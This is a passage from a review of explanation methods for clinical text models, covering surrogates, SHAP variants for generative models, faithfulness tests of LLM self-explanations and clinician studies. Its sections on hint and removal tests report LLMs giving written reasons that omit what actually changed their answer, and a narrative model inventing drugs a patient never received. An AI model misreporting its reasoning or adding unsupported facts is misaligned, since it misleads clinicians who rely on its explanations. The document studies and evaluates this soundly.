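In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained one linear surrogate model for each of 8,922 codes, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate for every note. They trained the surrogates on a coding model's predictions for tens of thousands of real discharge summaries rather than on altered copies with broken text. Each word has a fixed weight for each code, so the explanation doesn't change from run to run.

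The surrogates followed the original model fairly well on new notes, with a correlation of 0.79 between their outputs and the model's (1 is perfect). They were much worse at reproducing its yes-or-no decisions, with an F1 of 0.42. Wood-Doughty and colleagues think this is partly because the outputs were not proper probabilities. They suggest checking that the surrogate and the model agree on a prediction before using the surrogate to explain it, which is useful for LIME too.

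The surrogates' explanations also looked more plausible than the coding model's own attention weights. They counted as informative in 65 of 99 examples, compared with 48 for attention. However, those judgements came from a classifier trained to imitate a clinician's ratings. Its uncertainty interval for the surrogates ran from 39 to 59, which excludes the reported 65, so the size of the advantage is doubtful. The surrogates also cannot represent negation because they are linear, like LIME's.

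Other researchers have changed how LIME chooses its comparison cases. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes DLIME, which uses clustering to make explanations of similar cases more consistent. At the time, medical researchers rarely used such variants.

Edin and colleagues trained one version of the coding model to make the same predictions with about 90% of its input masked, hoping it would learn to ignore irrelevant words. The F1 of the input-times-gradient explanations rose only from 31.6% to 33.1%, and AttInGrad's from 41.5% to 41.9%. Choosing a better explanation method improved the explanations much more than retraining the model did.

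For some tasks, a hospital could use a model that can be explained without approximation, such as logistic regression. In Naylor and colleagues' study, when one patient had died and another had survived, BigBird ranked their risks correctly 83.6% of the time, and logistic regression did so 81.1% of the time. The hospital would have to decide whether the extra 2.5 percentage points are worth losing an exact account of how each word affected the estimate.

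## Explaining generative models: word scores and written reasons

A generative model asked about the man with pneumonia might answer "Probably bacterial pneumonia, treat at home with antibiotics". Someone has to turn that answer into a number before SHAP can score the words of his note. The scores are noisy, and calculating them can take hundreds of queries to the model. The model can also write out its reasons with almost no extra computation, and many readers prefer prose to scores. But tests on medical exam questions suggest that written reasons often leave out facts that changed the answer and cite facts that had no effect on it.

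### Turning an answer into a number

Token probabilities work well for one-token answers, such as "yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option. For a longer answer, their product is only the probability of one exact wording. Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. Some models also write long reasoning before they answer, so the answer's probability depends on that reasoning.

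Most methods therefore compare texts. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, remove tokens from the prompt, collect the new answer and measure its similarity to the original. They use the cosine between the two answers' TF-IDF values, which is high when the answers share distinctive words. A simplified version that only counts words shows the weakness of this measure:

| New answer | Similarity to "Pneumonia is likely" |
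|---|---|
| Pneumonia is unlikely | 0.67 |
| This suggests a chest infection | 0 |

The opposite conclusion scores higher than a near-paraphrase. Comparing sentence embeddings handles paraphrases better, but two opposite answers about pneumonia may still have similar embeddings.

Similarity also doesn't show in which direction the answer changed. A positive SHAP score from a mortality classifier means that a word raised the estimated risk on average, whereas a positive score based on similarity means only that the answer stays closer to the original when the word is present. Removing the word might make the answer more alarming, more reassuring or just longer.

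Despite its name, TokenSHAP doesn't compute Shapley values. It tests every copy of the prompt that is missing exactly one token, plus a random sample of other copies. A token's score is the average similarity for copies that contain it minus the average for copies that don't. For all eight copies of "no chest pain", this subtraction gives "no" a score of −0.225, which matches its simplified LIME score but differs from its Shapley value of −0.267.

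The evidence for TokenSHAP is also thin. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into general-purpose prompts and found that TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. Scores assigned at random should not differ between the two groups, but in this test they differed by 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's advantage could be noise.

### llmSHAP, step by step

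Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, use the real Shapley formula and examine what randomness does to it. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the input into items, such as symptoms or sentences.
2. Send the full prompt to the model and keep the answer as a reference.
3. Send the model every possible subset of the items.
4. Measure the similarity between each new answer and the reference, using sentence embeddings.
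5. Put the similarities into the Shapley formula in place of a classifier's predictions.

They tried it with GPT-4.1-mini on lists of symptoms, asking which disease the patient most likely had. They compared four versions, which keep different Shapley rules:

| Version | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player | Queries for 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every subset, new answer each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
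| Every subset, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three items | No | No | Yes | Up to 64 |
| Remove one item at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Completeness fails in the top row because the formula uses most subsets several times, adding their similarity in some places and subtracting it in others. These terms cancel for a classifier, but they may not cancel fully for a generative model, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. Storing one answer per subset makes them cancel again, but as Naudot and colleagues acknowledge, it can make the model look less random than it is. Another run would store different answers and produce different scores.

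The rule in the null-player column seldom applies, because random differences in wording usually change the measured similarity even when the model ignores an item. Suppose new answers to the unchanged prompt have an average similarity of 0.85 to the reference. If the software counts the reference as a perfect match with itself, removing an irrelevant symptom will appear to lower the similarity by 0.15 on average. Sending the unchanged prompt ten or twenty times would show how large this effect is, and any explanation should report it.

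The sliding window saves queries by testing subsets of a few neighbouring items while keeping all the others in the prompt. Naudot and colleagues correctly conclude that this breaks the rules, but their example leaves the other items out, contrary to their own method. In a corrected example, the list is "fever, cough, rash" and the similarity is 1 if fever and cough are both present and 0 otherwise. With a window of two, fever scores 0.50, cough 0.75 and rash 0. Fever and cough matter equally, but cough scores higher because it is in the middle of the list and so falls into both windows. The scores also sum to 1.25 instead of 1.

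A note split into 20 sentences has more than a million subsets. Using a window of three sentences takes at most 144 queries, and removing one sentence at a time takes 21, but averaging ten answers per prompt to reduce noise multiplies both figures by ten. Models that reason at length before answering make each query slower and more expensive.

In the symptom test, the version that reused stored answers agreed most consistently with the version that queried the model afresh each time. Removing one symptom at a time gave more erratic results. The test measured how well these shortcuts approximate the Shapley calculation, not whether the scores are faithful to the model. It also used a list of symptoms, which lacks the denied symptoms and repetition found in a clinical note.

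### Three sources of written reasons

A paragraph of reasons beside a prediction can come from three different arrangements, which may look identical on a screen:

| Arrangement | What produces the answer | What produces the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | A generative model | The same model |
| Outside explainer | A classifier | A generative model that studies the classifier's predictions |
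| Narrated scores | A classifier | SHAP calculates scores, and a generative model writes them up |

When a model explains its own answer, the explanation can misstate what the answer depended on. A separate model used to explain a classifier can describe the classifier's behavior incorrectly, and a model that puts word scores into prose can add claims that the scores don't support.

### Removing the facts that a model cites

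One way to test a self-explanation is to ask the model which facts were decisive, remove them and ask the question again. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ran the second query in a fresh session so the earlier conversation could not influence the reply. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral on general reading tasks and found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation.

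Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied a similar test to 100 American medical licensing questions from the public MedQA set. They used ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

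Their figures don't support their further conclusion that removing steps helped more often than it hurt. For ChatGPT-5, they compare the share of removals that corrected its 8 wrong answers with the share that spoiled its 92 right ones. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points across the three models, so removals spoiled more answers than they corrected.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, MedGemma-27B, OpenBioLLM-8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Of the concepts that the models cited, 23.3% changed the answer when removed.

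Neither figure means that the remaining reasons were false. An exam case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer, just as removing "HTN" may not change a prediction when "hypertension" remains. A model may also have seen the question in training. Afolabi and colleagues call their result a lower bound and suggest removing several steps at once. If the answer stays the same after all the cited evidence is removed, it is much harder to argue that the model needed that evidence.

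A concept can also seem decisive when it isn't, because an answer can change by chance. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in about 73% of repeated runs, so roughly 27% of repeats would differ even with nothing removed. That is close to the 28% of concepts that seemed decisive for this model. For the other five models, the share of concepts that seemed decisive was above each model's own chance level, in some cases by a wide margin.

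Chance may also explain why cited concepts passed the test more often when the answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%), which Bolla and colleagues call the "correctness paradox". They suspect that models reach many right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models are less stable on questions they get wrong, so any edit is more likely to change the answer. In their data, the more consistently a model answered a question, the fewer of its cited concepts passed.

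It is also unclear what the researchers removed in one of their worked examples. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose "low PTH" (parathyroid hormone) as the likely finding. Two of the three concepts that passed were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", but neither appears in the printed description of the baby. If the researchers removed the option "low PTH", the model had to change its answer.

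They also found that pairs of models agreed on 81.2% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The comparison probably counts different wordings as different concepts, because a single model's cited concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% between its own runs. The low overlap between models is therefore weak evidence that they reached the same answers for different reasons.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) designed a more careful test, though on older models and only 30 MedQA questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question without a given fact, which avoids broken sentences, and collected 50 responses to each version to reduce the effect of chance. They then measured the correlation between how much each fact changed the answers and how often the explanations cited it. A correlation of 1 means that the explanations cite facts in proportion to their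 effect.

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but all three scores are well below 1. One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, refuses food and insists that she is fat. Claude's answer was most affected by the fact that she arrived alert and oriented, which its explanations never mentioned. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. A doctor could have found those explanations sensible without learning what the choice of treatment depended on.

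### Planting a hint

Another test adds a misleading clue and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct:

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

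They detected mentions by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. The hint was also unusually blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat it as an instruction. A clinical equivalent would be a referral letter that says "probably reflux" about a patient with heart disease. If the model adopts the suggestion and justifies it from the symptoms, the doctor may mistake the referrer's repeated opinion for an independent second one.

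This is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the removal tests, because the researchers know what changed the answer, but it covers only one kind of influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider a diagnosis that it then supports with real evidence from the case. The explanation would omit the hint but still describe some of what produced the answer.

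In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a larger test with 1,804 medical questions and seven types of hint, including a supposed guideline, a user's suggestion and an unreliable source. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, and reported that none combined high accuracy with high safety.

Their faithfulness formula makes the safety scores hard to interpret. It counts the cases in which a model switches to the hinted answer and mentions the hint, then divides by all cases instead of just those with a switch. A model that never switches therefore scores zero. A model that switches in 80% of cases and mentions the hint in only a quarter of those scores 0.20, twice the score of a model that switches in 10% and always mentions it.

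All these medical tests use multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) proposes extending the removal test to free-text lists of possible diagnoses, which are closer to what a doctor would ask for.

### A generative model as the explainer of a classifier

The 2026 study *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, in *JMIR Medical Informatics*, tested how well GPT-4o could explain another model's classifications. That model, BioLinkBERT, is a BERT-type classifier that used research abstracts to classify studies as methodologically rigorous or not. The researchers chose 200 abstracts, deliberately including many that were difficult for the classifier.

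GPT-4o first saw how the prediction changed when each token was masked alone. It then chose 10 to 30 combinations to mask in each of ten rounds, and finally gave every token a score. One version could read the tokens, and the other saw only their position numbers. The researchers compared the scores with those from SHAP's PartitionExplainer and Integrated Gradients in a deletion test. The measure was the average change in the prediction, so higher is better:

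| Explainer | Deletion score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 | 0.202 to 0.247 |
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.200 to 0.244 |
| GPT-4o, with the tokens | 0.029 | 0.014 to 0.043 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.012 to 0.038 |

GPT-4o did badly even though it had more test results than SHAP, which used only 86 altered copies of a 512-token text. It scored "pilot" as evidence of rigour, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients scored it as evidence against rigour. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per abstract.

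The researchers attribute the failure to an inherent limitation of the model, but tests of one old model with one set of prompts can't establish that. GPT-4o had to work out hundreds of scores by reading a long list of predictions. Software should do this arithmetic, and a newer model that can run code could use it to calculate SHAP values.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients had nearly identical deletion scores, but their token scores had a correlation of only 0.37. Two methods can therefore do equally well on this test and still give different explanations. SHAP cannot have tested 512 tokens separately with 86 copies, so many neighbouring tokens must have shared credit.

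### Turning SHAP scores into prose

Kandala and colleagues proposed using a language model to write up SHAP scores for psychiatrists. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) built and tested a similar system to predict death in hospital among intensive care patients with acute heart failure. Its SHAP scores come from structured data, not from words in notes. The inputs are 18 variables, such as age, blood pressure and drugs given, plus features derived from the patient's codes in SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary.

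Qwen2.5, a generative model with 14 billion parameters, writes a narrative from the scores, the patient's notes, and a set of clinical facts and thresholds. The narrative can therefore include information from the notes that the risk model was not given. In the published example, it attributes low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs. This may be clinically sound, but a SHAP score for oxygen contains no information about why the oxygen is low.

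A second language model rated the narratives and a plain-text version of the SHAP scores from 0 to 1, over 30 repeated runs:

| Quality | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that the narratives did better on all four measures, but the difference in faithfulness is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the gains are in how the text reads. No clinician rated the narratives. A language model scored their usefulness, and that score is not evidence that they lead to better decisions.

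The language models also produced invented content despite strict instructions. In some runs, the output of a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, described a patient as receiving dobutamine and dopamine, drugs that support the heart and blood pressure, when the data showed neither. The larger model was more reliable but still added unsupported information. As one sensible safeguard, ordinary code rather than the language model wrote the sections listing the main factors and the patient's values. A display could show those sections first and label the rest as commentary.

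### One answer about one patient

Suppose a generative model advises sending the man with pneumonia home because he has no chest pain and only one lobe of his lung is affected. His doctor can check both facts in the chart and judge whether they justify the advice. Written reasons are useful mainly because doctors can check them this way, even if the reasons aren't faithful. But she can't tell from them whether something else also influenced the answer, such as a colleague's remark that he "looks fine".

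Word scores could show that the remark influenced the advice if its score stayed high over several runs and clearly exceeded the change that random wording produces. They could not show whether the remark made the advice safer or riskier, so she would have to read the answers the model gave without it.

To check whether these particular reasons are faithful, the doctor needs a more direct test than the percentages from exam questions. She can change "denies CP" to "has CP" and ask again in a fresh session, several times for each version. If the advice stays the same, the absence of chest pain was probably not decisive, even if the explanation said it was. Few doctors have time for this, but software could do it for the two or three facts an explanation cites.

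A clinician could also ask the model what finding would change its advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats answering this question as a separate ability from explaining the current answer, so a model may be good at only one of them. If the model replies that a low oxygen level would mean admission, the clinician can add a low reading to a copy of the note and see whether the advice changes.

If a classifier makes the prediction and a language model writes the explanation, the clinician needs to see the scores and values beside the explanation. Any written claim without a matching score came from the language model and is not evidence of why the classifier gave its estimate.

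## What clinicians say about the explanations

In surveys about text models, clinicians tend to prefer written reasons or whole sentences over individual highlighted words. They like SHAP plots better when the inputs are familiar measurements such as blood pressure. These opinions are evidence of how plausible and readable the explanations are, but only weak evidence of faithfulness, because in one test physicians accepted about half of the findings in explanations that researchers had falsified.

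### Four explanations of one mortality model

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 American clinicians about explanations of a text model, which few other researchers have done. About 78% of them were nurses. The model was a classifier that predicts death in hospital from admission notes, and the clinicians compared four ways of explaining it:

| Explanation | What the clinicians saw | Ranked it first |
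|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rationale | Written reasons for and against the prediction | 15 |
| LIME | Highlighted words, with darker shades for more influence | 12 |
| Similar patients | Other patients who resembled this one | 5 |
| Attention | Words highlighted in a single colour | 0 |

The figure for similar patients is what remains if every clinician ranked exactly one explanation first.

Fourteen clinicians said LIME's highlights matched their own thinking. One praised it for picking out "intubated" and "unresponsive", and another liked the dark shading on the patient's age. Others objected that some highlighted words had nothing to do with the outcome, or came from irrelevant parts of the note. Twenty-one clinicians made this complaint about attention, far more than about LIME, although nine liked its simple colouring. Sixteen found the rationales intuitive and 15 called them accurate. Suggested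 improvements to the rationales included adding numerical scores and citing evidence-based protocols.

The clinicians clearly preferred LIME to attention, but their 15 to 12 preference for rationales over LIME could be due to chance. If the two were equally popular, a split at least that uneven would occur about 70% of the time. The sample also included only about seven clinicians who weren't nurses, too few to show whether doctors would choose differently.

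The popularity of the rationales does not show whether they were faithful. GPT-4 received the classifier's prediction and wrote reasons for and against it, without access to how the classifier had reached it. If the classifier had relied on a row of asterisks, GPT-4 would probably still have written about the patient's age and breathing. A clinician who called a rationale accurate could only have meant that it fitted the patient.

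Praise for LIME has a similar limit. In Naylor and colleagues' test, "intubated" and "unresponsive" were also the only two words that LIME got right, so a clinician could approve of them without realising that LIME's list left out most of what the model used.

Hou and Wang also screened out examples with obvious errors. This made the comparison of formats cleaner, but the clinicians didn't see the failures they would meet in practice, such as a LIME list full of underscores and numbers. The survey covered confidence and trust too, but greater confidence helps only when the prediction is right. The survey didn't measure decisions, so it can't show whether any of the four explanations would improve them.

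### Words, sentences and narratives

A second study of a text model found a much stronger dislike of word scores. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a BERT-type classifier that identifies people at high risk of psychosis from interview transcripts. A small generative model first rewrites each part of the transcript as a third-person summary. The classifier runs on these summaries, and SHAP scores their words.

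Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable they found seven displays of the SHAP results, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Display | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Heatmap of tokens | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

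Fong and colleagues emphasise the combination of chart and narrative, which did best, but the single sentence did almost as well and seems the better choice. Software copies it from the text that the classifier read, so no further model can add anything to it. In the published example, the sentence describes someone "constantly dwelling on past problems". The narratives come from another generative model, which also draws on the neighbouring sentences and a quotation from the interview, and these may have had no effect on the prediction.

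Combining scores across a sentence also reduces the problem with negation, as does scoring "no chest pain" as one phrase. This is one of the few cases where the format clinicians prefer is also mathematically better.

The experts judged how the explanations were presented, though, and nobody tested whether the chosen sentences had led to the predictions. The summarising model wrote those sentences, so a clinician would need a link to the transcript to check them against what the patient said.

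### Agreeing with false explanations

Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues (2019), in *Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes*, tested whether physicians could tell real explanations from false ones. They used structured data with 41 clinical variables for patients with pneumonia. A logistic regression predicted which patients would die or develop severe complications, and LIME listed the six most influential findings for each of 40 patients.

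For ten of the patients, the researchers replaced those six findings with the six least influential ones but left the weights unchanged. Three physicians reviewed every explanation, knowing that some were false but not which. The table shows the share of findings that most of the physicians accepted:

| Patients | Real explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Died or had severe complications | 81% | 27% |
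| Did not | 76% | 77% |
| All | 78% | 52% |

Tajgardoon and colleagues conclude that physicians can distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones. Their figures support this for the very ill patients, but for the others the physicians accepted false findings as readily as real ones. One likely reason is that almost any normal test result seems to support a prediction of recovery. The 77% is imprecise because it comes from only five patients, but it is still a reason not to treat physicians' agreement as proof that an explanation is right.

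The physicians also rejected findings that the model probably did use. Headache appeared in all 30 real explanations and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rejected findings. Standard pneumonia severity scores omit headache, but almost all the models trained on these Pittsburgh patients included it. LIME's explanations were therefore probably correct to list it, although the rejections counted against them.

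All 40 predictions in the study were correct and confident, so it can't show how physicians would react to a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction, which is the more dangerous case.

Another weakness of ratings is that people may accept a reason simply because they have just read it. To guard against this, Kumarakulasinghe, Blomberg and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations on Clinical Machine Learning Classification Models*, had physicians rank the important features themselves before seeing LIME's choices. The model predicted sepsis from structured data. According to Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, the physicians agreed with 87% of the predictions, and LIME matched at least two of their features in 69% of cases. About 78% were satisfied with the explanations, though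 inconsistencies in LIME limited their trust.

Asking physicians to rank features first is a better design than asking them to approve LIME's choices afterwards. But the 69% means little unless we know how often features would match by chance. For example, if a physician and LIME each picked five features at random from a list of 15, they would share at least two about 57% of the time. Even a perfect match would show only that LIME's choices were plausible.

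### Familiar inputs get better ratings

In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians to review three cases each and rate the usefulness of explanations of cardiovascular risk from 1 to 5. A SHAP plot of the most important factors across all patients scored 4.5. Statements of how a change such as lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would affect the risk scored 4.2. LIME's explanations for individual patients scored 3.1, and one clinician called them "too technical for routine clinical use".

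This doesn't show that clinicians prefer SHAP to LIME, because the SHAP plot gave an overview of the whole model, while LIME explained one patient at a time, which is harder to read. The clinicians also saw SHAP plots for single patients, which would be the fair comparison with LIME, but the paper gives no rating for them.

The familiar inputs, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, probably explain much of the gap between the 4.5 here and the 2.18 for SHAP's word chart in the psychosis study. A cardiologist can interpret systolic blood pressure on its own, but a psychiatrist can infer little from a single word taken from an interview.

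Interviews with cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) gave similar results. Participants strongly supported SHAP and liked its bars and colours. One was pleased that it ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, as most relevant, because they would have guessed the same. Another said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." A short explanation cleared up confusion about labels and units, and some participants then asked for the plot to show normal ranges.

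Finding the expected marker at the top is reassuring, but this again only tests whether the explanation is plausible. Clinicians can also approve of SHAP while knowing little about it. The participant who didn't know what a SHAP value was could learn to read the bars in a minute, but the bars wouldn't show that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily among correlated measurements.

### What clinicians ask for in general

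For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked about two imaginary tools, one that warned of cardiac arrest from vital signs and one that ranked arriving patients by urgency. The interviews are therefore evidence of clinicians' general needs, but don't show whether LIME or SHAP meets those needs.

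The clinicians wanted to know which features had produced a prediction, especially when it disagreed with their own judgement. They saw explanations partly as a way to justify decisions to patients and colleagues. Several of their other requests go beyond what a list of word scores provides:

- how certain the model is about this patient
- what information it lacked, such as part of the patient's history
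- which changes over time led to the prediction
- what they could do next, such as order a test

The clinicians had little use for examples of similar patients when time was short, although they thought such examples could help with a difficult diagnosis. Similar patients also ranked low in the survey by Hou and Wang. The clinicians also wanted explanations to leave out the obvious. A patient's age may strongly affect the model's output, but highlighting it is useless if staff would do the same thing for a patient of any age.

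In deciding whether to keep using the tool, the ten clinicians cared most about whether it had repeatedly been right about their own patients. That standard is sensible for common events but poor for rare ones, because one clinician may see too few cases to notice that a model is failing. The ten were also already familiar with machine learning, so their colleagues might ask for something simpler.

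### How often researchers consult clinicians

Gambetti and colleagues found 31 studies, published since 2017 in leading journals and conferences, that tested explanations with people in a medical setting. Twelve used SHAP, and most of the 31 dealt with tables or images rather than clinical text. The studies had between 3 and 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had at least 30.

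In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), a panel of only five clinicians from one institution gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60 out of 5. The paper rightly warns against treating these scores as evidence of clinical benefit.

The survey counts 12 of 31 studies in which researchers sought clinicians' views before building the system, but lists only 11. That proportion probably overstates how common such consultation is, because the survey excluded studies in which researchers never asked anyone for their views.

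Gambetti and colleagues classed clinicians' reactions as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. The lack of negative results is weak evidence of approval, because teams whose tools were badly received may not have published, and some findings in the "neutral" group are quite critical. In one diabetes study, clinicians found reasoning from existing medical policies easier to understand than predictions with SHAP explanations. In another, they found SHAP too complex and preferred simple charts that compared the patient with others.

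### Seeing the model's workings or making clinical sense

The survey also describes a conflict between developers, who want to see how a model works, and clinicians, who want its output to make medical sense. It found this conflict in only one study, *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023). That study followed the design, at a Zurich hospital, of a tool that predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the brain after a haemorrhage. Only four of the 112 participants were developers, so the evidence is much broader for clinicians than for developers.

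The developers added Shapley values to show which measurements were driving the risk at each moment. A senior physician looked at the resulting heatmap and said, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The physician wanted to know whether the patient had actually developed the condition on a day when the risk was high, and whether a drug would lower the risk.

But the same physician had just said that another part of the screen, which listed the contributors to the patient's baseline risk, made sense. That list also used Shapley values, so the physician was objecting more to a dense display of changing laboratory results than to attribution scores. Bienefeld and colleagues' conclusion that Shapley values were unhelpful is a little too sweeping.

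Developers and clinicians disagreed more deeply when the tool relied on something unfamiliar. Developers hoped the model would discover new patterns, while clinicians trusted it when it repeated established knowledge. One junior doctor saw that a high white-cell count had raised the risk and wondered whether this might "just be a random correlation". The suspicion was reasonable, since the model was trained on 143 patients with 60 factors. Another physician pointed out that if an unexpected marker proved right, they would have learned something important.

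Bienefeld and colleagues also explain why granting clinicians' requests can be risky. Their model had learned correlations, so changing a creatinine value on the screen might lower the predicted risk even if lowering the patient's creatinine would do nothing to prevent the condition. The cholesterol statements that the ten physicians rated 4.2 could lead to the same mistake. One of those physicians liked being able to tell patients what to change, but only a causal model could justify such advice.

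Developers and clinicians want compatible things from an explanation unless the model relies on odd evidence, such as a row of asterisks or an unexplained blood marker. Clinicians most need to know what the model used in those cases. A display that shows only medically sensible reasons would probably get high ratings, but it would hide the model's use of odd evidence. A better display would keep the odd items, mark them as unexpected and link each to its place in the record. Clinicians might like it less, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose between the two.

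## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Researchers have to observe clinicians' decisions to learn whether an explanation helps, because ratings only show which explanations clinicians like. In experiments that separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation, a good model's prediction tends to improve accuracy and the explanation adds little. Most of these experiments use images or tables. No published experiment seems to compare clinicians' decisions about real notes with and without LIME or SHAP scores, so the closest evidence on text comes from medical coders.

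### Separating the explanation from the prediction

To test whether explanations help, an experiment should have clinicians judge the same or similar cases alone, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation. Comparing only the first and last conditions would credit the explanation with any benefit that came from the prediction. The cases must also include some that the model gets wrong, because an explanation that only makes clinicians more likely to follow the model will look helpful whenever the model is right.

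Suppose that doctors read 100 notes and decide whether each patient needs intensive care. A classifier is right about 70 of the patients and wrong about 30. The table gives invented results:

| What the doctors see | Agree with the 70 right predictions | Agree with the 30 wrong predictions | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note only | 55 | 8 | 63 | 77 |
| Note and prediction | 60 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
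| Note, prediction and explanation | 64 | 20 | 84 | 74 |

The explanation raises agreement with the model from 70 to 84 but lowers the number of correct decisions from 80 to 74, because the doctors accept four more right predictions and ten more wrong ones.

A study that used only the 70 correct predictions would have found that the explanation raised accuracy from 86% to 91%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations but, as it acknowledges, included only cases in which the advice was correct.

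The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the doctors in the example kept accepting right and wrong predictions at the same rates, the explanation would start to help once the model was right more than about 85% of the time. An experiment with an unusually large share of errors can therefore make an explanation look worse than it would be in practice. Researchers can avoid this by reporting results separately for right and wrong predictions.

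Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. In their terms, over-reliance means relying on the model when it is less accurate than the clinician, and under-reliance means not relying on it when it is more accurate. For numerical estimates, they measure how far a clinician moves towards the model:

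$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

The weight of advice is 0 if a clinician keeps her own estimate and 1 if she adopts the model's. Suppose she first estimates a pregnancy at 200 days, sees a model's estimate of 220 and settles on 215. Her weight of advice is 0.75, which indicates high acceptance. But if the true figure is 205 days, her error has doubled from 5 days to 10.

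Studies can test whether the content of an explanation matters by adding a condition with false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) showed clinicians a recommended insulin dose with randomly shuffled reasons, without telling them the reasons were false. If clinicians decide equally well with real and shuffled reasons, the content of the reasons can't be what helps them.

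### Coders with and without supporting evidence

*MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing highlighted text. Two novice and two intermediate coders coded the same 100 Chinese hospital records three times, with three-week breaks between rounds. They worked once without suggestions, once with codes suggested by a system called MSMN, and once with codes suggested by MKE-Coder, which also showed supporting sentences from the record. Two advanced coders decided which codes were correct.

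| Gain with MKE-Coder's codes and evidence | Novices | Intermediate coders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with working alone | 8.65% | 3.35% |
| Accuracy, compared with MSMN's codes | 6.66% | 3.30% |
| Speed, compared with working alone | 34.15% | 37.38% |
| Speed, compared with MSMN's codes | 26.02% | 33.00% |

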